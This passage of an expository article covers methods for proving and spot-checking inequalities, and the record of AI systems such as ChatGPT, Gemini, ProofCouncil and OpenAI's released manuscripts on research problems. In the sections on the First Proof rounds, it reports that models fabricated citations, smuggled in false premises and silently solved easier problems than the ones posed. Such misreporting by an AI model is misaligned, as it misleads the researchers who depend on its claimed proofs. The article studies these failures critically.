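Adding a constant to every root of p or q adds the same constant to every root of p ⊞ q and changes no differences. We can therefore assume that the roots of each polynomial add up to zero, so that p has the form

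x³ − Ax + b.

The squares of its roots add up to 2A, so A is positive unless p is x³, which is an equality case already.

When we expand the squares in Φ, the cross terms cancel, leaving twice the sum of 1/d² over the three differences between roots. Call these differences d₁, d₂ and d₃, taken in cyclic order so that they add up to zero. Then the sum of the 1/d² equals the square of 1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + 1/d₃, which is

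(d₁d₂ + d₂d₃ + d₃d₁)² / (d₁d₂d₃)².

The numerator is 9A², and the denominator is the discriminant of the cubic, 4A³ − 27b². Hence Φ = 18A²/(4A³ − 27b²), or

1/Φ = 2A/9 − 3b²/(2A²).

In degree 3, both A and b simply add under ⊞. If q is x³ − Bx + c, then p ⊞ q is x³ − (A + B)x + (b + c). The terms 2A/9 and 2B/9 cancel from the inequality, which becomes

((b + c)/(A + B))² ≤ (b/A)² + (c/B)².

The fraction on the left is a weighted average of b/A and c/B, with weights A/(A + B) and B/(A + B). Squaring is convex, so the square of this average is at most the weighted average of the squares, which is at most their sum. This proves the inequality for every real-rooted cubic. Equality requires b = c = 0, which makes the roots of both cubics equally spaced, as in x³ − 3x.

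As a numerical check, take p = x³ − 3x + 1 and q = x³ − 3x. The value of 1/Φ is 0.5 for p and about 0.667 for q, which add up to about 1.167. For p ⊞ q = x³ − 6x + 1, the value is about 1.292.

### Why degree 4 is harder

The cubic proof depends on the coefficients adding, and in degree 4 they no longer do. Take two quartics with no x³ or x term, x⁴ − Ax² + C and x⁴ − Bx² + D. Their convolution is

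x⁴ − (A + B)x² + C + D + AB/6.

Testing a Hermite polynomial would reveal whether the last term of the convolution formula had been omitted. For x⁴ − 6x² + 3, 1/Φ is 1/3, so 1/Φ should be 2/3 for the polynomial's convolution with itself. The correct convolution, x⁴ − 12x² + 12, gives exactly this value. Without the last term, the coefficients are simply added, which gives x⁴ − 12x² + 6. For that polynomial, 1/Φ is only 5/9, so the theorem appears to fail.

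For these special quartics there is still a short proof. Writing z for C/A², the same kind of calculation as before gives

1/Φ = A·f(z), where f(z) = 2z(1 − 4z)/(1 + 12z).

The roots are real when z lies between 0 and 1/4. On that interval f is concave, and its maximum is at z = 1/12, the value for the Hermite polynomial. Let w be A/(A + B) and let y be D/B². The ratio for p ⊞ q is then the weighted average, with weights w and 1 − w, of

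wz + (1 − w)/12 and (1 − w)y + w/12.

The first of these points lies between z and 1/12, and the second between y and 1/12, so f is at least as large at these points as at z and y, respectively. The inequality then follows from concavity. For example, the quartic with roots ±1 and ±2 has 1/Φ ≈ 0.197, and its convolution with itself has 1/Φ ≈ 0.508, well above the required 0.395.

This argument leaves out the x term of a general quartic. Each further degree adds another coefficient and more products like AB/6, so a proof that takes the degrees one at a time would never finish. Numerical tests in the first few degrees would not prove the general case either, as Shapiro's inequality shows.

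### The proof for all degrees

Srivastava and his co-authors use the heat flow instead of coefficients. The heat flow changes a polynomial over time, with each root moving at a speed equal to its score. Running the flow on p for time a and on q for time b, then taking the convolution, gives the same result as running it on p ⊞ q for time a + b.

Let J be the linear map that turns small movements in the roots of p and q into the resulting movements in the roots of p ⊞ q. Comparing speeds at the start of the flow shows that J sends a times the scores of p, together with b times the scores of q, to a + b times the scores of p ⊞ q. The main lemma is that

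‖J(u, v)‖² ≤ ‖u‖² + ‖v‖²

whenever the entries of u add up to zero and so do those of v. Scores meet this condition because each reciprocal difference occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It follows that

(a + b)²Φ(p ⊞ q) ≤ a²Φ(p) + b²Φ(q).

Choosing a = 1/Φ(p) and b = 1/Φ(q) makes the right side equal to a + b. Dividing by (a + b)²Φ(p ⊞ q) and rearranging then gives the theorem.

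A spot check shows that a proof without the lemma's condition would rest on a false statement. If every root of p and q moves up by 1, then every root of p ⊞ q moves up by 2, so the left side is 4n and the right side is 2n.

The proof of the lemma uses a theorem on the convexity of roots, and this step requires real-rootedness. Related inequalities can still be tested numerically. *Spectral Structure in Finite Free Information Inequalities and p-Stam Phase Transitions* (2026) considers versions that measure the size of the scores with a power other than 2. It reports counterexamples in every case tested with a power above 2, and conjectures that the inequality holds for powers above 1 and up to 2.

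### What the AI systems submitted

On 4 and 5 February, before publishing the questions, the organisers tried them on Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Only one answer to Question 4 attempted the general case of degree 4 and above. ChatGPT wrote it in response to a prompt that discouraged web searches.

Srivastava assessed the answer in the appendix that Abouzaid and colleagues added in March. The answer's first three pages collected standard facts. The plan was to adapt Nelson Blachman's 1965 proof of the original Stam inequality, which concerns sums of independent random variables. The answer then claimed that Φ(r), where r = p ⊞ q, can be read off from the residues of (r′/r)′ at the roots of r, and that a calculation with residues would complete the proof, but it didn't give the calculation. Srivastava wrote that the claim was wrong and that the sequence of steps made no sense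 to him.

The simplest quadratics are enough to refute the residue claim. The residue of a function at a point c is the coefficient of 1/(x − c) in its expansion there. For r = x² − 1,

(r′/r)′ = −1/(x − 1)² − 1/(x + 1)²,

which has residue zero at both roots. The residues are zero for x² − 4 too, but Φ is 1/2 for the first polynomial and 1/8 for the second, so the residues cannot determine it.

Srivastava also had two objections to the strategy as a whole. The scores of p and q never appeared in it, although the inequality compares them with those of p ⊞ q. It also didn't use the fact that ⊞ preserves real roots, and the inequality is false for arbitrary polynomials. For example, let p be x³ − 3x + 1 again, but let q be x³ + 2x, which has two imaginary roots. In the cubic formula, A is then 3 for p and −2 for q, and p ⊞ q is x³ − x + 1. The values of 1/Φ for p and q are 0.5 and about −0.444,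 which add up to 0.056, while the value for p ⊞ q is about −1.278. Any argument that ignores real-rootedness would also prove this false case, so it must contain what Tao calls a global error.

OpenAI's own team did better during the week the questions were open, 6 to 13 February, producing a proof quite different from the human one. Garza-Vargas and colleagues have read it and believe it is correct, although they did not check every line, and there is now a formal version in Lean. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that companies' internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models across the first round. The organisers did not grade outside submissions or verify how much human help went into them.

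### Four kinds of failure

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the failures described in the *First Proof* appendix into four types. Spot checks help catch some of these types.

| Type of failure | Example from the first round | What a spot check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Citing lemmas that the named paper does not contain | Nothing, if the invented lemma is true |
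| Smuggled premise | Assuming that two probability measures are equivalent, which is true in two dimensions but not in three | Refute the premise, if there is a simple enough example |
| Changed problem | Replacing the polynomials in the question with related ones for which the answer was known | Nothing, if the easier statement is true |
| Local steps that do not fit together | Choosing neighbourhoods of a surface's edges and corners that do not overlap | Refute the choice, since every edge ends at a corner |

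They don't classify Question 4, but the residue claim fits their description of a smuggled premise, a substantial statement with no proof or citation. Two answers to Question 7 relied on another false statement, a supposed theorem about a map's fixed points and its Lefschetz number, a whole number computed from the map. Shmuel Weinberger, who posed the question, refuted it with a very simple counterexample, the map that slides the real line along itself. This map has no fixed points, but its Lefschetz number is −1.

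Some answers to Question 2 also solved an easier problem. The question asks for one function that works for every representation in a certain class, but ChatGPT or Gemini sometimes constructed a different function for each. The mistake is like proving a bound with a constant that depends on n when it shouldn't. Testing the construction on one representation at a time would not reveal this, so a reader has to check that the proof chooses the function before the representation, as the question requires.

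Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also examined eight new answers to Questions 1, 2 and 5 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model. All eight were wrong, and each had at least one smuggled premise, but none contained a confirmed fabricated citation. An automatic search for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", followed by a model's judgment of each match, caught a bad premise in only four of the eight. In the other four, Gemini had applied a real theorem or formula where it did not hold, without using any such phrase. The sample is tiny and one person did the manual audit, so the proportions mean little, but the missed cases suggest that testing a premise's content is better than searching for suspicious wording.

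### The second round

The second round, in May and June, had different problems and formal grading. Abouzaid and colleagues published the editorial decisions in June. ProofCouncil, an academic system built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, passed on six of the ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro itself and a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, passed on five each, and Princeton's system passed on one. ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186 and ChatGPT's cost $117. Because of a technical failure, ProofCouncil gave no answer to one problem that ChatGPT solved, which may be why Howlett gives the best score as "six or seven".

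Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, concerned an inequality, and no system solved it. It asks how large a four-dimensional box R must be if a certain kind of map can send it onto another box S. One of the two alternatives in the conclusion compares the volume R₁R₂R₃R₄ with

S₁ · S₂^(1/2) · S₃^(3/2) · S₄,

where the subscripts number the side lengths in increasing order. Both expressions have degree 4, as they should. The Princeton system's answer stated two false inequalities on its first page, and a referee refuted them by scaling. Multiplying both boxes by c multiplied the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. ChatGPT's answer would have survived that test. It quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such result. The quoted statement is true, so no choice of boxes could refute it.

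Another problem was to find the probabilities p for which a weighted average of independent variables is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. Each variable is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Small cases rule out many values of p. With two equal weights and p between 1/2 and 1, the average reaches p only if both variables are 1, and the probability of this is p², which is less than p. With three equal weights and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two variables must be 1. At p = 0.4, this has probability 0.352, which is again less than p.

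These cases rule out every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1, where the inequality holds. Tests have found no failure below 1/3, but Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who posed the problem, could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it for the whole range up to 1/3 may be as hard as proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil passed by finding the failures and proving the inequality for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The UCLA system's answer claimed to prove the inequality for the whole range, but the referees rejected it after constructing a counterexample to one of its lemmas.

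### An inequality about spaces of curves

Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zürich, one of ProofCouncil's developers, had already published a research inequality proved by AI. His *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (2025) concerns the space of all curves with g holes and n marked points. Each assignment of whole-number exponents to the marked points, with total 3g − 3 + n, determines a positive fraction called an intersection number. Schmitt's theorem is that this number is smallest when one exponent equals the total and the others are zero, and largest when the exponents are as equal as possible.

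Known values make the claim easy to test. With no holes, the intersection number is (n − 3)! divided by the product of the factorials of the exponents, and the theorem becomes a familiar fact about such quotients. With two holes and two marked points, the exponents add up to 5. As the first exponent goes from 0 to 5, the numbers are

5, 15, 29, 29, 15, 5,

all divided by 5760. With one hole and two marked points, every choice gives 1/24, so a strict version of the inequality would be false. Like quadratics in Question 4, this smallest case gives equality throughout and cannot show which way the inequality should go.

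The proof covers every g and n. It fixes all but two of the exponents and moves units from one of those two to the other. The Khovanskii–Teissier inequality, a theorem from algebraic geometry, implies that the resulting sequence of intersection numbers is log-concave, meaning that the square of each term is at least the product of its neighbours. In the example, 15² = 225 is greater than 5 × 29 = 145. The sequence is the same in reverse because swapping the two marked points doesn't change the intersection numbers, and a positive log-concave sequence with this symmetry can't fall before the middle. Making two exponents more equal therefore never reduces the intersection number.

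GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found and formulated this argument. Schmitt published the prompts and conversations with the paper, and part of the proof has a formal version in Lean. Readers can check the rest by reading it, which is easier than for many generated proofs because the argument is short and its main step is a published theorem.

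## Computer algebra and formal proof

Spot checks cannot prove most inequalities, and a person or a model reading a proof can miss an invalid step. Someone who needs certainty therefore wants a proof that takes no judgment to check. For many polynomial inequalities, a single identity is such a proof. Harder ones may need a computer algebra system or a proof assistant, and the reader then has to know what they are still taking on trust.

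### Sums of squares

A certificate is extra information that makes a claim easy to verify, however hard the certificate was to find. For the claim that x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4x for every real x, one certificate is the identity

x⁴ − 4x + 3 = (x² − 1)² + 2(x − 1)².

Expanding the right side confirms the identity, and squares are never negative, so the claim is true. The certificate also gives the equality case, since the squares are both zero only at x = 1.

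A program can find the identity by treating 1, x and x² as three separate quantities p, q and r. Since x² is both q² and pr, there are many ways to write the polynomial in terms of them, one for each number t:

3p² − 4pq + 2tq² − 2tpr + r².

If this expression is non-negative for all real p, q and r, it is a sum of squares. Completing the square in r leaves (3 − t²)p² − 4pq + 2tq², which is non-negative for all p and q only if t is positive and 2t(3 − t²) ≥ 4. That condition simplifies to (t − 1)²(t + 2) ≤ 0, so t must be exactly 1, which gives the identity above. With more variables there are many unknowns like t, and programs find them by semidefinite programming, a numerical method for solving such conditions. Avigad (2015) lists Pablo Parrilo's use of it among the ways to verify that a polynomial is positive.

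Only one value of t works because of the equality case. A solver that uses rounded decimals may return t = 0.9999999, which is not a valid certificate, so the program has to guess the exact value and then check the identity exactly. Replacing 3 with 3.1 in the original polynomial removes the equality case, and an interval of values around 1 works. A known equality case also narrows the search, because every square in the certificate must be zero there. In this example, each squared polynomial must have x − 1 as a factor.

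Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. The standard example, due to Theodore Motzkin, is

M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y²,

which is non-negative by AM-GM on its first three terms. Suppose M were a sum of squares. M equals 1 whenever x or y is zero, so none of the squared polynomials could contain a term in x alone or y alone. They could contain only a constant and multiples of xy, x²y and xy². The coefficient of x²y² in the sum would then be a sum of squares of real numbers, but in M it is −3. A failed search for a certificate is therefore no evidence that an inequality is false. Multiplying by a positive factor can help, and here

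(1 + x²)M = (1 − x²y²)² + x²(1 − y²)² + x²y²(x² − 1)²,

so M is non-negative after all.

Feedbagel's *Sostactic* describes tools for Lean in which a Python program looks for a sum of squares and Lean checks the result. The tools can prove polynomial inequalities that Lean's usual methods, *nlinarith* and *positivity*, cannot.

Other functions need other methods, such as interval arithmetic. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, required hundreds of inequalities. According to Avigad, most of them state that at every point of a box, at least one of several functions is positive. Interval arithmetic can prove such a claim by bounding the functions over an entire box at once and subdividing any box where the bounds are too loose.

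### Tao's tool for estimates

Tao's May 2025 prototype handles estimates of the form f ≤ C·g, where the size of the constant C doesn't matter. It splits the domain according to which variable or term is largest, takes logarithms, and solves a linear program in each case.

One example is the estimate a²b ≤ C(a³ + b³) for positive a and b. The sum a³ + b³ is at most twice its larger term, so up to a constant we can replace it with that term. With u = log a and v = log b, the estimate becomes 2u + v ≤ 3u if a ≥ b, which follows from v ≤ u. If b ≥ a, it becomes 2u + v ≤ 3v, which follows from doubling u ≤ v. This is the power-law criterion split into cases, and a program can prove each case by adding multiples of known inequalities.

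When an estimate is false, the linear program finds exponents that give a counterexample. Take the earlier false claim a²b ≤ C(a³ + bc²), and let u, v and w be the logarithms of a, b and c. In the case where a³ is the larger term on the right, v ≤ u would have to follow from 3u ≥ v + 2w. It does not, because u = 0, v = 1 and w = −1 satisfy the second inequality but not the first. Multiplying these three values by a large positive factor keeps the second inequality true and makes v − u as large as we like, so no constant C works. The scaled values correspond to the points a = 1, b = N and c = 1/N that refuted the claim earlier.

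In *A tool to verify estimates, II*, Tao says he then rebuilt the program twice and turned it into a small, flexible proof assistant. Its documentation, *A mathematical proof assistant*, by teorth (Tao's GitHub username), gives the simple example of proving x < 7z + 2 for positive x, y and z with x < 2y and y < 3z + 1. The program assumes the opposite, x ≥ 7z + 2, and finds that adding this to x < 2y, z > 0 and twice y < 3z + 1 gives the contradiction 0 > 0. It can print the multipliers (here 1, 1, 1 and 2), so a reader can check the proof by hand without trusting the software.

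If the goal is x < 7z instead, the program prints x = 7/2, y = 2 and z = 1/2. These numbers satisfy the hypotheses but make both sides of the goal 7/2, so the strict inequality fails. According to the documentation, such a point doesn't always refute the original problem, because the linear program uses only the hypotheses that are inequalities.

### O-Forge

Choosing the cases is often the hard part of proving an estimate. O-Forge, a program by Khaitan and Ganesh, uses a language model such as Gemini to propose the cases and the algebra system Mathematica to check each one. A bad proposal does not produce a false proof, because a case in which the estimate fails will not pass the check.

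For the estimate xy ≪ x log x + e^y, the model has to find the boundary y = 2 log x. Mathematica's *Resolve* function then tries to prove the inequality on each side. *Resolve* needs a specific constant, so O-Forge tries values from 1 to 10,000. Every example that Khaitan and Ganesh tested worked with a constant of at most 2.

The sum S(h, m) from the section on limits requires splitting the range of the index d instead. The natural boundaries are near h and hm, and the terms are roughly (d + 1)/h² below the first boundary, 1/d between the two and h⁴m⁴/d⁵ above the second. The first and last ranges contribute at most a constant and the middle one about log m, which explains the bound 1 + log(m²). The model proposes only the boundaries, and Mathematica works out the simplified terms because Gemini got them right only occasionally.

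Besides these two case studies, Khaitan and Ganesh tried about a hundred problems. They report that functions of two or three variables usually needed at most four pieces and that splitting by the order of the variables often worked. But they give no success rate, and the two problems they quote are easy: over all positive n, the sum of 1/nᵖ is ≪ 1 if p > 1, and the sum of rⁿ is ≪ 1 if |r| < 1. Both are true for each fixed p or r, but a limit test shows that no single constant works for all p > 1 or for all |r| < 1. At p = 1.001 the first sum is about 1000.6, and at r = 0.999 the second is 999.

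A user of O-Forge has to trust Mathematica. *Resolve* returns "True" without a proof that anyone could check, and its code is not public. Khaitan and Ganesh acknowledge this but found no good substitute. Two open solvers, CVC5 and MetiTarski, failed to prove even that log x ≤ log y implies exp(x) ≤ exp(y), and the Lean methods Khaitan and Ganesh tried were inadequate for logarithms and exponentials.

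The user also relies on two steps that *Resolve* does not check. First, the pieces must cover the domain. A split into y ≤ log x and y ≥ 2 log x, for example, would leave out the points in between. Second, the language model must translate the user's question into the right formula, since Mathematica would also verify a different inequality if it happened to be true.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

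*Even more on AI and math*, a post on the AI fails blog, describes how uncomfortable it can be to have a proof without a certificate. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved an open problem that the author, a computer scientist, first posed in 2015, with a proof more than seven pages long. He and a colleague had the AI look for faults in the proof, partly by checking many examples, and it found none. He believed the proof was correct, but found it so hard to follow that he wrote his own two-page proof.

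Checking such a proof in Lean would have settled whether it was correct, but would not have made it easier to understand. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The proof can come from a person, a language model or a search program such as LIPS, and the check does not depend on how reliable that source is. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, therefore uses formal proofs to remedy the unreliability of language models, and tests the method on open problems.

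An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof with the word *sorry*, which Lean accepts with a warning. A reader should therefore check that the finished proof contains no *sorry* and adds no axioms of its own. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. The remaining risk is mostly that the formal statement doesn't mean the same as the original problem. The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so a person has to compare the statement with the problem.

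### Testing the formal statement

A reader can also spot-check a formal statement by evaluating it at equality cases and at the edges of the domain to see whether it behaves as the original statement should.

Division by zero is an edge case in Lean, where every function must return a value for every input and x/0 = 0 by convention. If someone formalises x + 1/x ≥ 2 with the hypothesis x ≥ 0 instead of x > 0, the statement is false because at x = 0 it becomes 0 ≥ 2, although on paper the expression has no value there. If the task were to find the minimum of x + 1/x under the same hypothesis, a prover could answer 0, which is correct only under Lean's convention. Logarithms have a similar convention, under which log(−3) is log 3. The implication that CVC5 and MetiTarski failed on is therefore false in Lean without the hypothesis that x and y are positive. With x = 2 and y = −3, log x is less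 than log y, but exp(x) is greater than exp(y).

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division rounds down, so 1/2 = 0. The claim a² − 3ab + b² ≥ 0 is false at a = b = 1, where the left side should be −1. If a and b are natural numbers in Lean, the subtraction gives 0 and the whole expression is 1. The formal claim is true for all natural numbers because none of them is negative. Nesbitt's inequality is true, but it becomes false under these conventions. At its equality case (1, 1, 1), the three fractions are each 0 and 3/2 rounds down to 1, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1.

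A misplaced constant is harder to catch by evaluation. For example, it is true that for every n there is a C with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≤ C, but false that one C works for every n. No single value of n distinguishes the two claims, so a reader has to check whether the statement introduces n or C first.

Hypotheses need a test too, because anything follows from hypotheses that contradict each other. In an example from Tao's documentation, y and z are positive integers, x ≥ y ≥ z and x + y + z ≤ 3, and the goal is to prove z = 1. When the proof starts, however, the printed hypothesis is x + y + z < 3. This is probably a slip in the documentation, but it makes the hypotheses contradictory. The only solution of the original conditions is (1, 1, 1), where the sum is exactly 3, so the strict inequality leaves no solutions and z = 5 would follow as well as z = 1. Finding one point that satisfies every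 hypothesis rules out such a contradiction.

Another good test for a statement with a sharp constant is to try to prove it with a slightly better constant. If Lean accepts a proof of a + b ≥ 2.1√(ab) for all positive a and b, something is wrong with the formal statement, because the inequality is false at a = b = 1.

Problem 124 on the website that collects Paul Erdős's open questions concerns a list of whole numbers, the bases, each at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) over the bases d is at least 1. The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of a given base at most once. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version in Lean that counted 1 as a power of every base. A harder version that excludes 1, posed in a 1996 paper, remained open. Erdős's later wording was unclear about which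 version he meant.

The difference matters for the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, which meet the condition because the fractions add up to about 1.05. If 1 is excluded, every available power is a multiple of 3, and so is every sum of them. Unlike the easier version, the harder version therefore needs the further condition that no number above 1 divides all the bases.

The formal statement also mistakenly required the fractions to add up to exactly 1, instead of at least 1, which made the theorem weaker. The bases 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1 and satisfy both conditions, so a reader who tested only this equality case would have missed the error. The bases 3, 4 and 5 give 13/12, which satisfies only the intended condition. Aristotle also proved the corrected statement, so the error did no lasting damage.

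### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that none of the proofs contained a *sorry*. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that it had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

The October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, selected from an unreleased model's results on about 4,000 problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's count as 300 main results in Lean out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. The share is lower by problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) says formal code accompanies 127 of the 372, or about 34%.

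In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the formal proofs matched the original problems. They also report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%, so a reader has to check whether a Lean proof covers the full problem or only a special case. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a reader can sometimes verify by evaluation alone, and the rest are general proofs.

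OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and says that some results without a formal proof may contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). It has promised to make corrections and keep the earlier versions public.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that these revisions addressed problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

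Accounts differ on who found the errors. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the errors. Either way, the count of seventeen withdrawn or revised manuscripts is a poor guide to the error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 papers in two days.

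Independent checking since then has been slow. At the end of November, Infobae still listed only the three withdrawals. It reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which are the majority. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage.

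Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He would have rejected it immediately as a referee, according to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Lee also showed one of the headline results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This is weak evidence of an error, since models sometimes reject correct proofs.
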